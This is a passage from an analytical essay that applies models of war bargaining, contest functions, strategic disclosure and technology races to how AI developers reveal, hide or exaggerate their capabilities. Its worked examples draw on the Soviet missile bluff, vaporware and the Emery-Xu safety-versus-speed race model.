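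Reed had to infer how much each government was hiding, because no archive records it. Reed used a statistical model in which the unexplained variation in conflict can change with the balance of power, and treated greater unexplained variation near parity as a sign of missing information. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) gives this approach some support, arguing that neither researchers nor participants can observe beforehand what finally turns a dispute into war, since participants who could would have settled. But a statistical model can also predict badly because it omits something that everyone at the time knew.

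Fey showed that learning can raise the risk of war, so more conflict does not always mean less information. If fighting costs each side 10 dollars and the challenger starts with no idea of its chances, one piece of bad news reduces the variance of its estimate by a third but raises the risk of war from 80% to 84%.

Gibilisco and colleagues add that states choose how much to learn about their own strength, which complicates the evidence further. In their model, war is most likely when this learning takes a moderate amount of resources, even though private information is more common when it takes few. They conclude that a correlation between private information and war is hard to interpret as evidence for or against bargaining models. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide how much to spend on elicitation, and a firm that tests its model lightly has less private information to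 misreport.

These data measure parity in what outsiders can see, such as armies and steel output, and states that match on those measures may differ greatly in real strength. For AI developers, the visible quantities would be published scores, computing capacity and staff. If Reed is right, these figures are least useful when they are equal, because hidden differences then decide the outcome. This does not show that developers with equal true capabilities have more to hide.

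Better communication may remove the effect of parity on conflict. Conrad (2015), in *How Democratic Alliances Solve the Power Parity Problem*, agrees that parity in observable capabilities, including those of allies, leads challengers to miscalculate and makes conflict more likely. But when the target's allies are more democratic, parity has no overall effect on the probability of conflict. Conrad argues this is because democratic allies are better at coordinating their power and at letting potential challengers know they have done so.

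*Informational Aspects of Conflict* (Wärneryd 2010) models more precisely when secrets between equals do harm. Two players each have the same chance, *q*, of being weak. A strong player always beats a weak one, and players of equal strength have even odds. Fighting destroys part of the prize. A mediator can guarantee peace only if a fight would leave no more than 1/(1 + *q*) of the prize intact. When *q* is 20%, a mediator can guarantee peace as long as fighting would leave no more than 83% of the prize. When *q* is 80%, the limit falls to 56%.

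Peace fails here between two equally strong players because each thinks the other is probably weak. The danger comes from their not knowing they are equal, rather than from parity itself, since two strong players who expected strong opponents would settle more easily. Two AI developers that had secretly reached the same breakthrough might be in this position, each believing it was ahead.

### When uncertainty makes states cautious

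Later research seems to contradict Reed. Bas and Schub (2016) found in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* that states are less likely to start conflicts when the outcome is harder to predict. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, *When Does War Transpire?* (2017), the likelihood of conflict falls from 15.6% to 9.7% as uncertainty rises from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the expected number of new conflicts per year falls from around 11 to less than 1. Within regions, the annual number falls by about three quarters, although some regional estimates of the likelihood of conflict were not statistically significant.

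Bas and Schub measured uncertainty across many states rather than within a pair. When several powers are about equally strong, any of them might join a war and change its outcome, so a government considering an attack has reason to be careful. A dominant power can attack a weak neighbour without worrying much about who else might join. They argue that the relative strength of two states is a poor indicator of how uncertain the outcome of a war between them would be.

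Their result therefore concerns unpredictability, while Reed's concerns private information, and both may be correct. Bas and Schub tested private information separately in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), using secret alliances. A state with more numerous or more powerful secret allies than its opponents expect is stronger than it looks, and researchers can later measure the difference from the treaties. Bas and Schub found that this hidden strength made conflict more likely. Their evidence is more direct than Reed's because it measures an actual secret, but it does not show that evenly matched states have more hidden strength than unequal ones.

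Leaders may also feel more certain than they should. *Certainty and War* (Schub 2016) draws on a collection of declassified American security documents from Cold War crises. It finds that certainty was associated with peace when State Department officials were closely involved, but was more often misplaced and associated with war when presidents marginalised them, as at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and in Iraq in 2003. An AI developer's leaders could likewise be sure of a rival's weakness because they had not consulted the people who would have doubted it.

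None of these studies measured misreporting. A dispute dataset records a successful bluff as a year of peace, because the opponent backed down or never issued a challenge. It also does not distinguish wars that began through an honest mistake from wars that began through a lie. Even a perfect correlation between parity and war would therefore not show whether closely matched rivals mislead each other more often.

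### What a small exaggeration is worth

The motive to misreport is easier to analyse with a contest function, a rule that turns the rivals' performance into their chances of winning. In the simplest one in Wärneryd's survey, a player's chance is its share of the total effort. A logistic contest function uses the difference in performance instead. If a firm leads by *d*, its chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*md*)).

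Here *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning the race. *d* is negative if the firm is behind.

As a firm's lead grows, its chance of winning, *P*, rises at the rate *mP*(1 − *P*), which is largest when *P* is 0.5. If *m* is 6, a value chosen only for illustration, a firm that is level with its rival and persuades others that it is 0.1 better than it is raises its believed chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. The same exaggeration raises that chance only from about 95% to 97% for a firm that is 0.5 ahead, and from about 5% to 8% for a firm that is 0.5 behind.

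How much closeness matters depends on *m*, the decisiveness of the contest. With *m* = 1, the same exaggeration raises the level firm's chance of winning by only 2.5 percentage points, and the firm 0.5 ahead gains nearly as much. With *m* = 20, it raises the level firm's chance from 50% to 88%, while the firm 0.5 ahead was already practically certain to win. So the motive to exaggerate is strongly tied to parity only in a race where small leads are decisive, and the value of *m* for the AI industry is unknown.

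The contest function may also reconcile Reed's finding with the absence of special secrecy between evenly matched firms. Suppose every firm's true performance could be 0.1 higher or lower than outsiders think. With *m* = 6, a firm that looks level with its rival then has a 35% to 65% chance of winning, while a firm that looks 0.5 ahead has a 92% to 97% chance. The same hidden capability creates much more doubt about the winner when the race is close.

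These gains assume that people believe the claim. A rational rival knows that a firm in a close race has a strong motive to exaggerate, and will discount what it says. Suppose all firms near parity add 0.1 to their claims and everyone knows it. Rivals subtract 0.1 and arrive at the truth. They would also subtract 0.1 from an honest firm's claim, and its believed chance against an equal would fall from 50% to 35%, so it exaggerates too. Misreporting could therefore be more common near parity and still deceive no one, unless some firms exaggerated more than others and listeners could not tell which.

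How much a firm gains from exaggerating also depends on whom it persuades. An investor who funds firms in proportion to their chance of winning will reward a small exaggeration most when the race is close, but one who backs only firms with at least an 80% chance will reward it most when the firm is just below that threshold.

A small misstatement between equals changes the rival's odds a great deal but hardly affects how hard it competes. In Wärneryd's simplest contest, if both firms value the prize at 100 and have the same costs, each spends 25. If one firm appears 20% stronger, meaning that effort costs it correspondingly less, the other still spends 24.8. If it appears 20% weaker, the other spends 24.7. Only large differences discourage a rival much. Against an opponent three times as strong, it spends 18.75.

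*Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2022) models a newcomer with private knowledge of its talent who faces an established competitor whose talent everyone knows. Before they compete, the newcomer can send a costly signal of its ability. It does so only when it is exceptionally talented, and then both sides benefit, because the established competitor stops wasting effort on a contest it will probably lose. A newcomer of ordinary ability sends no costly signal, so its rival must rely on other evidence. An earlier version of the paper found that talented newcomers may want to pass for less talented ones, or the reverse, depending on how newcomers compare with the established competitor.

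### The Soviet missile bluff

The Soviet missile claims of 1957 to 1961 are a difficult case for the parity hypothesis, because the side that made them was far behind. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced, truthfully, that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. In January 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a party congress that serial production of intercontinental missiles was under way. That November he said that one factory had turned out 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. He did not mention their range, so listeners could easily assume the missiles could reach the United States.

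In February 1960 American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they had reduced their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. The United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles and more than 600 heavy bombers. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that American forces could do as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, who reconstructed the episode for the RAND Corporation in the 1960s, treated the Soviet claims as a campaign of deception.

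The contest function helps explain why such a weak competitor might bluff. A firm that is far behind gains little from a small exaggeration, but it can choose a larger one. With *m* = 6, a firm 0.5 behind that exaggerates by 1.0 raises its believed chance of winning from 5% to 95%. The same exaggeration takes a firm at parity from 50% to nearly 100%, a gain about half as large. For an exaggeration of any given size, the gain is greatest for a firm that starts half that distance behind, because it then appears equally far ahead. Parity is therefore the best starting point only for very small exaggerations.

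The Soviet Union also benefited because others did not know how far behind it was. After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the two countries were level or that the Soviets were ahead. In the contest function, a competitor that is 0.5 behind but looks level is believed to have a 50% chance of winning. Honesty would lower that by 45 percentage points, to 5%. Perhaps the hypothesis should refer to believed rather than true parity, since the effect of a competitor's claims depends on what its audience already thinks. If so, a researcher who compared only true capabilities would look for misreporting in the wrong places.

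Khrushchev could bluff about Soviet missiles because the Soviet Union was a closed country, American spy planes had photographed only parts of it, and nobody had to fire the missiles to maintain the claim. Wärneryd observes, about a model in which mediation always prevents a fight, that a nation loses nothing by lying about its strength if it never has to fight. Wärneryd also suggests that a nation might hide its present capability while it tries to build up for the future, although silence from a powerful nation would be surprising and could therefore look like weakness.

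By exaggerating its strength, however, the Soviet Union helped to provoke an American build-up that left it further behind. The supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 American presidential election and added to the pressure for a large missile programme, which continued after the gap turned out to favour the United States. An AI developer that falsely claimed a lead could have the same effect on a rival with more money.

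This bluff shows that a competitor can find bluffing worthwhile even when it is far behind its rival. One case cannot show how often laggards exaggerate, though, and historians remember this one partly because it was so large and satellites exposed it. The comparison with AI fits best when a developer describes a model it has not released, because once a laggard sells access to its model, any customer can discover within hours that it is weak.

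### Rivals who can check

The missile case also points to an argument against the parity hypothesis. Closely matched rivals can often check each other's claims. AI developers with similar models have staff who know what such a model should be able to do and roughly what it costs to run. Each developer can also buy access to the other's released products and run its own private tests on them. Most customers have neither the staff nor the tests. A developer far behind the leader may also struggle to judge whether a surprising result is possible, since it has never come close to producing one.

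Rivals also have a commercial reason to publish what they find. This should discourage a firm in a close race from making a claim that its competitors can easily disprove. But a rival also benefits from casting doubt on a true claim, so a rival's criticism, such as Altman's criticism of the Mythos announcement, is not neutral evidence.

Checking works better against large lies than against small ones. Suppose a model truly solves 60% of one kind of task, and a rival tests it on 200 of them. Because of chance, about 95 out of 100 such tests would give a result between 53% and 67%. The rival could expose a claim of 75% but not one of 62%. To distinguish 62% from 60% with the same confidence, it would need more than 2,000 tasks and the same harness as the developer.

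In a close race, two points may be enough to change the ranking, and a developer can gain most of that without reporting a false number, as OpenAI did through its choice of prompting method for GPT-4o. Checking by rivals probably pushes firms near parity towards such small distortions, which are hard to prove and easy to defend as reasonable choices. In the logistic example, small distortions are also most valuable near parity. Large bluffs make more sense for a competitor that is well behind and can keep others from checking its claims.

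A direct test of this prediction would compare the number and size of misleading claims with how close the developers' capabilities were at the time. Researchers who study war have records of disputes going back to 1816, but there is no comparable record of misleading claims about AI. Anyone who compiled one would also have to measure the developers' true capabilities independently, because a successful exaggeration would make two unequal developers look equal, and the case would be misclassified as near parity.

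## Announcing, bluffing and staying silent in a research race

A firm with a private breakthrough has to decide whether to reveal it, and a firm without one may be tempted to claim one anyway. Economists have studied both decisions and reached different conclusions about what silence signals. Buyers usually take it as a sign of a poor product, but a rival may take it as a sign that the firm is still hard at work.

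### Why silence should look like weakness

Suppose four firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each can prove its quality for free, and none can fake the proof. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, so a firm that proves its quality is 3 can charge 3.

If every firm is silent, buyers pay the average, 2.5, for all four products. The firms with quality 3 and 4 can get more by proving their quality, so they disclose. Buyers now know that a silent firm has quality 1 or 2, so they pay it 1.5. The firm with quality 2 would get more by disclosing, so it does too. Only the firm with quality 1 stays silent, and buyers pay it 1, the same as if it had disclosed.

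Unravelling does not require competing sellers, as Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. In one example, a single seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples, and may be vague about the number inside but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Buyers assume the lowest number that fits the promise, so the seller might as well state the true number.

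This argument covers only statements that someone can later check. Grossman contrasts them with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. When quality is hard to check but failure is easy to see, a warranty can take the place of proof, since buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty. An AI developer could offer something similar by charging only for the tasks its system completes.

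### Why some firms stay silent anyway

Now suppose that proving quality costs 0.6, perhaps because the firm must pay for tests. While everyone is silent and buyers pay 2.5, only the firm with quality 4 gains by disclosing, since it keeps 3.4. The average quality of the silent firms then falls to 2. The firm with quality 3 would keep 2.4 after paying for its proof, so it discloses as well, and buyers pay the remaining two firms 1.5 each. The firm with quality 2 would keep only 1.4 by disclosing, so it and the firm with quality 1 stay silent.

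The same cost can produce more or less silence, depending on what buyers already believe about silent firms. If buyers had paid silent firms only 1 from the start, the firm with quality 2 would have disclosed, and buyers would have been right about the one firm that stayed silent.

Some firms may have no evidence to show. Suppose again that disclosure is free, but half the firms at each level of quality have never tested their products. Buyers cannot tell these firms from those hiding a bad result. If every firm with proof of quality 3 or 4 discloses, the silent firms have an average quality of about 2.17, so a firm with proof of quality 2 does better by hiding it. Similarly, outsiders cannot tell an AI developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and disliked the result.

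Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a result much like Grossman's for a salesman who has several pieces of data. The buyer must be able to verify both the data and the salesman's statement that there is nothing more to report, which Milgrom noted is a lot to assume. Milgrom then considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown.

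A buyer can reason this way only if they know how many facts there are. Suppose a test score depends on luck alone and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best of 5 runs would average 83, and the best of 20 would average 95. A reader who sees a score of 95 without knowing the number of runs cannot tell whether the model is strong or the tester ran the test many times.

Real audiences may also be too trusting. In the laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. If the buyers in the example kept paying 2.5 to silent firms, the firms with quality 1 and 2 would profit from saying nothing.

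Disclosure can also help competitors. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the firm's cash flows, and uses this idea to explain why managers disclose selectively. In a research race, the best results may be the most damaging to reveal because rivals would learn the most from them. Silence is then hard to interpret, since the strongest and weakest firms may both stay silent for different reasons.

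### Disclosing to make a rival give up

A firm may disclose a result even though disclosure helps a rival, if it also leads the rival to quit. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leader that has finished the first stage of a project and a follower that has not. The leader's result is a number between 0 and 1, which only the leader knows. The leader decides whether to pay for a second stage and whether to prove its result to the follower. The follower later gets its own result and decides whether to continue, without seeing whether the leader has continued.

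Disclosure is a very small burden for the leader, but a leader that meant to quit would not bother with it. The follower can therefore take disclosure as proof that it will face competition. Gill calls this the signalling effect. Disclosure also has an information transmission effect, because a follower with a worse result can use the leader's result to catch up partway.

Gill suggests that Boeing may have disclosed for this reason. In January 2003 the company designated a planned airliner the 7E7 and described this as a signal of its commitment to building the aircraft. It released technical details as development went on.

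In the model, a firm whose first result is *x* ends up with a product worth (1 + *x*)/2 on average. If both firms finish, competition cuts each firm's earnings to a fraction α of its product's value. The second stage costs *c*. A firm continues if *x* is at least 2*c* − 1 when it is sure its rival will quit, or at least 2*c*/α − 1 when it is sure its rival will continue.

Take α = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5. A follower that thinks the leader has quit will always continue, but one that knows the leader is continuing needs a result of at least 0.25. Suppose also that disclosure lets a follower that is behind close half the gap between the two results. Gill's equations then give the following strategy for the leader:

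- With a result below about 0.18, it abandons the project and says nothing.
- With a result between about 0.18 and 0.31, it continues and discloses.
- With a result above about 0.31, it continues in secret.

A follower that hears nothing knows that the leader has either quit or done very well, and it continues if its own result is at least 0.19. If the leader discloses a result of 0.25, the follower needs at least 0.25 to continue, so disclosure drives out any follower between 0.19 and 0.25. But if the leader discloses a result of 0.6, even a follower that starts at 0 closes half the gap, rises to 0.3 and stays in the race. The leader therefore announces good results and hides very good ones. If the follower could close only a tenth of the gap, the leader would announce every result it thought worth pursuing.

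That pattern appears when competition is weak and the second stage has a moderate cost. If the second stage is cheap and competition is not too strong, both firms continue whatever their results. Disclosure then cannot drive the follower out but might help it, so the leader stays silent.

When the second stage is expensive, the leader continues only if its result is good enough, and it can safely announce that result. For example, with *c* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, it continues if its result is above 0.2. A follower that learns of this gives up, no matter how good its own result is. If competition is strong enough, as it is with these numbers, there is another equilibrium in which the leader says nothing and the follower still gives up.

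The follower is most likely to read silence as strength when competition is strong and costs are moderate. With α = 0.4 and *c* = 0.35, a follower that expects the leader to continue needs a result of at least 0.75, so it drops out three times in four. It is therefore worthwhile for the leader to continue with any result, however poor. The follower can work this out, so it expects competition whether or not the leader discloses. Disclosure would not strengthen that belief and might help the follower. In other equilibria, the leader always discloses because the follower would take silence to mean that the leader had quit, but Gill finds these unconvincing.

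The leading AI developers probably resemble the case in which everyone continues anyway. Anthropic or OpenAI is unlikely to stop building frontier models because of one test result, though either might give up a particular product. Gill's model also excludes bluffing, because the leader must prove its exact result or say nothing.

### Hiding a discovery so that a rival wastes its effort

A rival that will not leave the race may still change how it competes. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each can use an existing technology or first search for a faster one, as some makers of Covid-19 vaccines did with mRNA. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and license it to its rival, or keep it secret.

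Suppose that, on average, the old technology takes five years to produce the vaccine, the new one takes one year, and finding the new one takes two and a half years. At every stage, success is equally likely to come at any moment. Firm A has found the new technology, firm B has not, and the winner receives 100. Assume for now that the firms' running costs are too small to matter.

If A licenses the technology to B, each firm has an even chance of winning, worth 50. Without the licence, B would use the old technology and win one time in six, which is worth 16.7. B will therefore pay up to 33.3 for the licence, and A receives 83.3 in total.

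If A says nothing, B keeps searching for a technology that A already has. A then wins 85.7% of the time, so secrecy is worth slightly more to A than licensing. A gains because B is making a mistake, and B would switch to the old technology if it knew what A had found. But the vaccine arrives after 0.86 years on average, compared with 0.5 years if the firms had shared the technology.

This calculation assumes that B has not made the discovery, but A cannot be sure of that. If B has also made it, A can use a patent to shut B out, which gives A a strong incentive to file for one. Some legal systems weaken this incentive with a prior-use defence, which lets a firm keep using a technology it developed independently before someone else patented it. The more likely this defence is to succeed, the less A gains from a patent.

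A larger prize also favours secrecy. The price B pays for a licence partly reflects the running costs it saves by finishing sooner, and these savings matter less as the prize grows. In the example, when the prior-use defence always succeeds, the firms share every discovery only if the prize is less than 5.8 times the average cost of developing the vaccine with the old technology. When it succeeds at most three-quarters of the time, they can share in equilibrium however large the prize is. With a very large prize and a strong enough defence, Kim and Poggi find an equilibrium in which neither firm discloses anything.

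An AI developer may have an even stronger reason to hide a new training method. If it published the method without a patent, it would collect no licence fee, and in the example it would have an even chance worth 50 instead of the 85.7 it could expect from secrecy. It might also want to hide that it had made a discovery at all, because B could change its plans if it knew.

### When firms stop disclosing

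When a firm should announce a result depends on what it gains by waiting. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that do not know whether the first stage of their project is possible. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm that succeeds early announces its solution, and one that succeeds later keeps it secret. A firm that goes long enough without succeeding quits.

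Firms become discouraged as time passes. Suppose both start with a 50% belief that the problem is solvable and that, if it is, each has a constant chance of solving it, taking a year on average. If both would announce a success but neither has done so after a year, that belief falls to about 12%. A firm that then finds the solution has reason to hope that its rival will soon give up.

In one example, the first stage is worth 60 and the second is worth 40. There is a 30% chance that the rival has already solved the first stage in secret; otherwise, it is about to quit. A firm that has solved the first stage earns 85 on average if it keeps quiet, but 71 if it discloses, because the rival can then use the solution to compete for the second stage. Early in the race, the rival is not about to quit and might solve the problem itself, so the firm prefers to announce its success and secure the reward.

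Once firms stop announcing successes, silence becomes less informative. Silence late in the race could mean that nobody has solved the problem, or that somebody has and is waiting for the others to drop out. For AI developers, this reasoning applies better to a single line of research than to the whole race. A developer that made a method work just as its rivals were abandoning it would have a good reason not to tell them.

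In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016), a firm gains from waiting for a different reason: its breakthrough, which rivals cannot observe, becomes more valuable as the firm works on it. But a rival could patent first and end the race, and fear of this can make firms disclose their inventions before developing them properly.

Other forces can make firms disclose too late. A firm that delays ignores the money its competitors are still spending on the same problem. If it may drop out of later races, it also undervalues what other firms could build on its invention.

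Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted their model to the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. In the fitted model, the socially best research time was 43% longer than the time firms took, and the innovations firms patented had only 62% of their potential social value. Weaker patents that left room for two firms instead of four would have raised welfare by 46%. These numbers are uncertain because nobody could observe how quickly a breakthrough gained value, so Hopenhayn and Squintani chose growth rates that roughly matched the industry's research times and returns.

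The fear of being beaten grows with the number of competitors. It should also be strong near parity, because a rival is then more likely to be close to the same breakthrough. An AI developer in that position might announce or release a model early, even if it would have preferred to keep working on it in secret.

### Announcing products that are not ready

Firms often announce products that do not exist yet. The computer industry calls a product "vaporware" if it arrives long after its promised date or never arrives. Microsoft's competitors complained that the company sometimes announced software it had not developed, according to a 1995 marketing study that Gill quotes.

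Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies announced between 1985 and 1995. Gill reports that at least six months passed between announcement and launch for 60% of them, and at least a year for 22%. These gaps were not necessarily delays, since a company can announce a distant date and meet it, but 47% of the products were more than three months late.

Many of these delays were probably honest. In the Standish Group's 1995 survey of 8,000 American software projects, only 16% finished on time, on budget and with every planned feature. A company that expected such problems and still promised an early date may have been bluffing, but the delay alone doesn't show what the company expected.

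In a model by Bayus and colleagues, a firm with low development costs can meet an early deadline more easily, so promising one suggests to rivals that it will be a tough competitor. The promise is believable only if missing the date is expensive, and antitrust penalties make it so.

Suppose a firm gains 8 by keeping a rival out, and an inefficient firm that promises an early launch date would miss it 75% of the time. If the penalty for missing the date is 12, the inefficient firm's expected penalty is 9, so it does not bluff. An efficient firm that would miss the date 10% of the time has an expected penalty of only 1.2, so it makes the promise. If the penalty is 8, the inefficient firm's expected penalty is 6, so it makes the promise too, and the rival cannot tell the two firms apart by their announced launch dates.

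Investors can also punish delays. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed their deadlines for new products and found that announcing the delay reduced a firm's market value by 5.25% on average. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) treats product announcements as cheap talk, like the claims states make in a crisis, and finds that concern for reputation can make them partly informative.

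Even an established firm may have a reason to bluff. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an incumbent and a possible entrant that each have a private estimate of demand for a new product. The incumbent can discourage the entrant by announcing plans to make the product, or by staying silent so that the entrant thinks it will not sell. The incumbent's best strategy depends on how well it can forecast demand and how much demand an early announcement would bring:

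- If its forecasts are poor and an announcement would bring little demand, it announces plans that it may not intend to carry out.
- If its forecasts are good and an announcement would bring little demand, it stays silent even when it plans to make the product.
- If its forecasts are good and an announcement would bring a lot of demand, it announces its true plans.

A false announcement can also hurt the firm that makes it, by delaying purchases of its current product. Suppose 100 customers are about to buy, and news of a better product makes 40 wait. A firm with 70% of the market loses 28 sales, while its rivals lose 12. A firm with 10% of the market loses only 4, while its rivals lose 36. An earlier article, also called *Vaporware* (2008), finds that misleading announcements benefit a firm only if its market share is low enough and its new product is a large enough improvement. This contradicts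 the common view that mainly dominant firms use the tactic.

AI customers often pay by the month or for each use, so they have less reason to wait for the next model before buying. A false announcement by an AI developer would probably influence investors, potential staff or a rival's research plans more than it would influence customers.

### Which conditions AI developers appear to meet

Economists developed most of these models with other industries in mind, so the right-hand column below is a judgement based on what AI developers have done in public, not a test of the models.

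| Condition | Favours | Do leading AI developers appear to meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is cheap and hard to fake | Disclosure | Partly. Customers and outside testers can examine a released model, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. |
| The audience knows what evidence exists and distrusts silence | Disclosure | Often not. The public first learned of Claude Mythos through a leak, and readers rarely know how many tests a developer ran. |
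| A rival may soon announce the same result | Disclosure | Probably, when developers are near parity. |
| News of a lead could make a rival quit | Disclosure | Rarely. A rival might drop one product but is unlikely to leave the race. |
| Disclosure would teach rivals something useful | Silence | Yes for training methods, but much less for test scores. |
| The prize is very large, prior users have strong rights, and rivals would adapt to the news | Silence | Partly. The prize is very large and rivals can change their plans, but it is unclear how much prior-use rights matter for AI methods. |
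| Rivals assume that a silent firm is still competing | Silence | Yes. Few rivals would take a quiet month at Anthropic or OpenAI as a sign that it had given up. |
| The audience must act before it can check the claim | Exaggeration | Yes for unreleased models and promised dates, but not for long once a model is on sale. |
| A firm loses little if others find out that its claim was false | Exaggeration | Unclear. Frequent releases give a developer a reputation to protect, but one that is about to sell shares may care less about it. |
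| The firm has few sales to lose if customers wait | Exaggeration | Mostly not. This fits small challengers better than the leaders. |

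## How knowing a rival's strength changes an AI race

Leading AI developers have several reasons to hide or distort what they know about their own systems, but revealing the truth might not make the race safer. A developer that learns exactly how strong its rival is may become more careful or more reckless. Two sides that agree on the odds can settle in Fearon's bargaining game, but there may be no settlement to reach in a race to build something dangerous.

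### Safety against speed

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a risky military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. The danger arises because taking care takes time. Each state has a fixed capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is *x* − *s*, so each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The logistic contest function, with decisiveness *m*, then gives each state's chance of winning.

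The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s*. Otherwise, a disaster harms both states equally, and each receives 0. If the technology works, a state receives 1 if it wins and 1 − *η* if its rival wins, where *η* is enmity, or how much a state loses when its rival wins. With enmity of 0.9, a state receives only 0.1 if its rival wins safely, which is hardly better than a disaster.

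Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which capability is unknown, private or public. When it is unknown, states cannot judge even their own strength, and all choose the same safety level. When it is private, each state knows only its own strength, and stronger states choose more safety because they will probably win anyway. When it is public, both states' choices depend on the gap between their capabilities.

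### A small gap that everyone can see

The arithmetic is easiest when decisiveness is infinite, meaning that the state with the higher performance always wins. Suppose that enmity is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth about 0.4 to the laggard. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The laggard would therefore overtake, so the leader would have to choose a lower safety level to stay ahead.

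The leader has to lower its safety level, *s*, until the laggard would do no better by overtaking it than by losing. The laggard gets almost *s* − 0.1 by overtaking and 0.1*s* by losing, and these are equal when *s* is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The laggard chooses a safety level of about 0.01, which brings it level in performance and keeps the leader from raising its own safety level. The leader wins and then has an 89% chance of causing a disaster.

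In this limiting case, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity (*η*), up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's is (1 − *η*) times the leader's. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 would allow the leader a safety level of 0.5, and a gap of 0.9 or more would allow it to take no risk. Two exactly equal states would choose no safety, and disaster would be certain. Lower enmity helps both sides. If it were 0.3, a gap of 0.1 would give the leader a safety level of 0.33 and the laggard 0.23.

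When enmity is high, a wide gap makes the leader careful but not the laggard. At enmity of 0.9, the laggard's safety level never rises above 0.1, however far behind it is. This does no harm in the limiting case, because the laggard never wins and so never uses the technology. But AI developers that are behind still train, test and sell their own models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also counted the loser's safety level, both states took less care and the risk of disaster rose.

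### When ignorance is safer

If capability is private and decisiveness is infinite, a state's safety level is its capability divided by 1 + *η*, again capped at 1. The table shows the results of both formulas for three pairs of states, with enmity at 0.9.

| Capabilities of leader and laggard | Leader's safety level if capability is private | Leader's safety level if capability is public |
|---|---|---|
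| 1.90 and 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.19 and 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

A strong leader feels secure until it learns that its rival is just behind. A middling leader cuts corners because it fears that its rival is stronger, and it can stop once it learns that the rival is weak. Two weak states take risks whether or not they know each other's strength.

The average effect depends on which pairs of capabilities are common. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the risk of disaster is 27% when they are public, 13% when they are private, and zero when they are unknown. Making capabilities public is dangerous whenever two states are close together, while keeping them private is dangerous mainly when both states are weak, which happens less often when the range is wide. But if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk is 63% when they are public,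 65% when they are private, and 44% when they are unknown, so even in a race that the smallest lead decides, making capabilities public is not always worse than keeping them private.

Public knowledge looks better when luck plays a larger part, which corresponds to a smaller *m*. Two states that know they are level each choose a safety level of 2/(*mη*), up to 1. With enmity (*η*) of 0.9, that level is 0.11 when *m* is 20 and 0.37 when *m* is 6. When *m* is below about 2.2, neither state cuts safety, because doing so would hardly change its chance of winning. In a simulation with capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when *m* was above 6. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

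They suggest that decisiveness rises as researchers become surer of what will work, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that they could build a bomb, and the Americans pressed ahead despite Edward Teller's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere. But the war had also spread by then, so greater enmity could also explain the change.

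Decisiveness in the AI industry may still be low, since leading developers often overtake one another. It could rise if a leader's models help it build new models faster than its rivals can. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI is beginning to speed up its own development, and OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". If such tools allow a small lead to grow, public knowledge that the race is close will become more dangerous.

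Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the space race as a case of rivals discovering that they were close. Each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the United States underestimated Soviet progress and did not hurry. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed Vanguard project higher priority. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January. The United States sped up after a public demonstration of its rival's progress, but the episode does not show that it gave up much safety to do so.

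Their example of a wide gap under secrecy is the Soviet missile bluff. They argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by proving its true capability, but doing so would have exposed the weakness the bluff was meant to hide.

### What a lie would be worth

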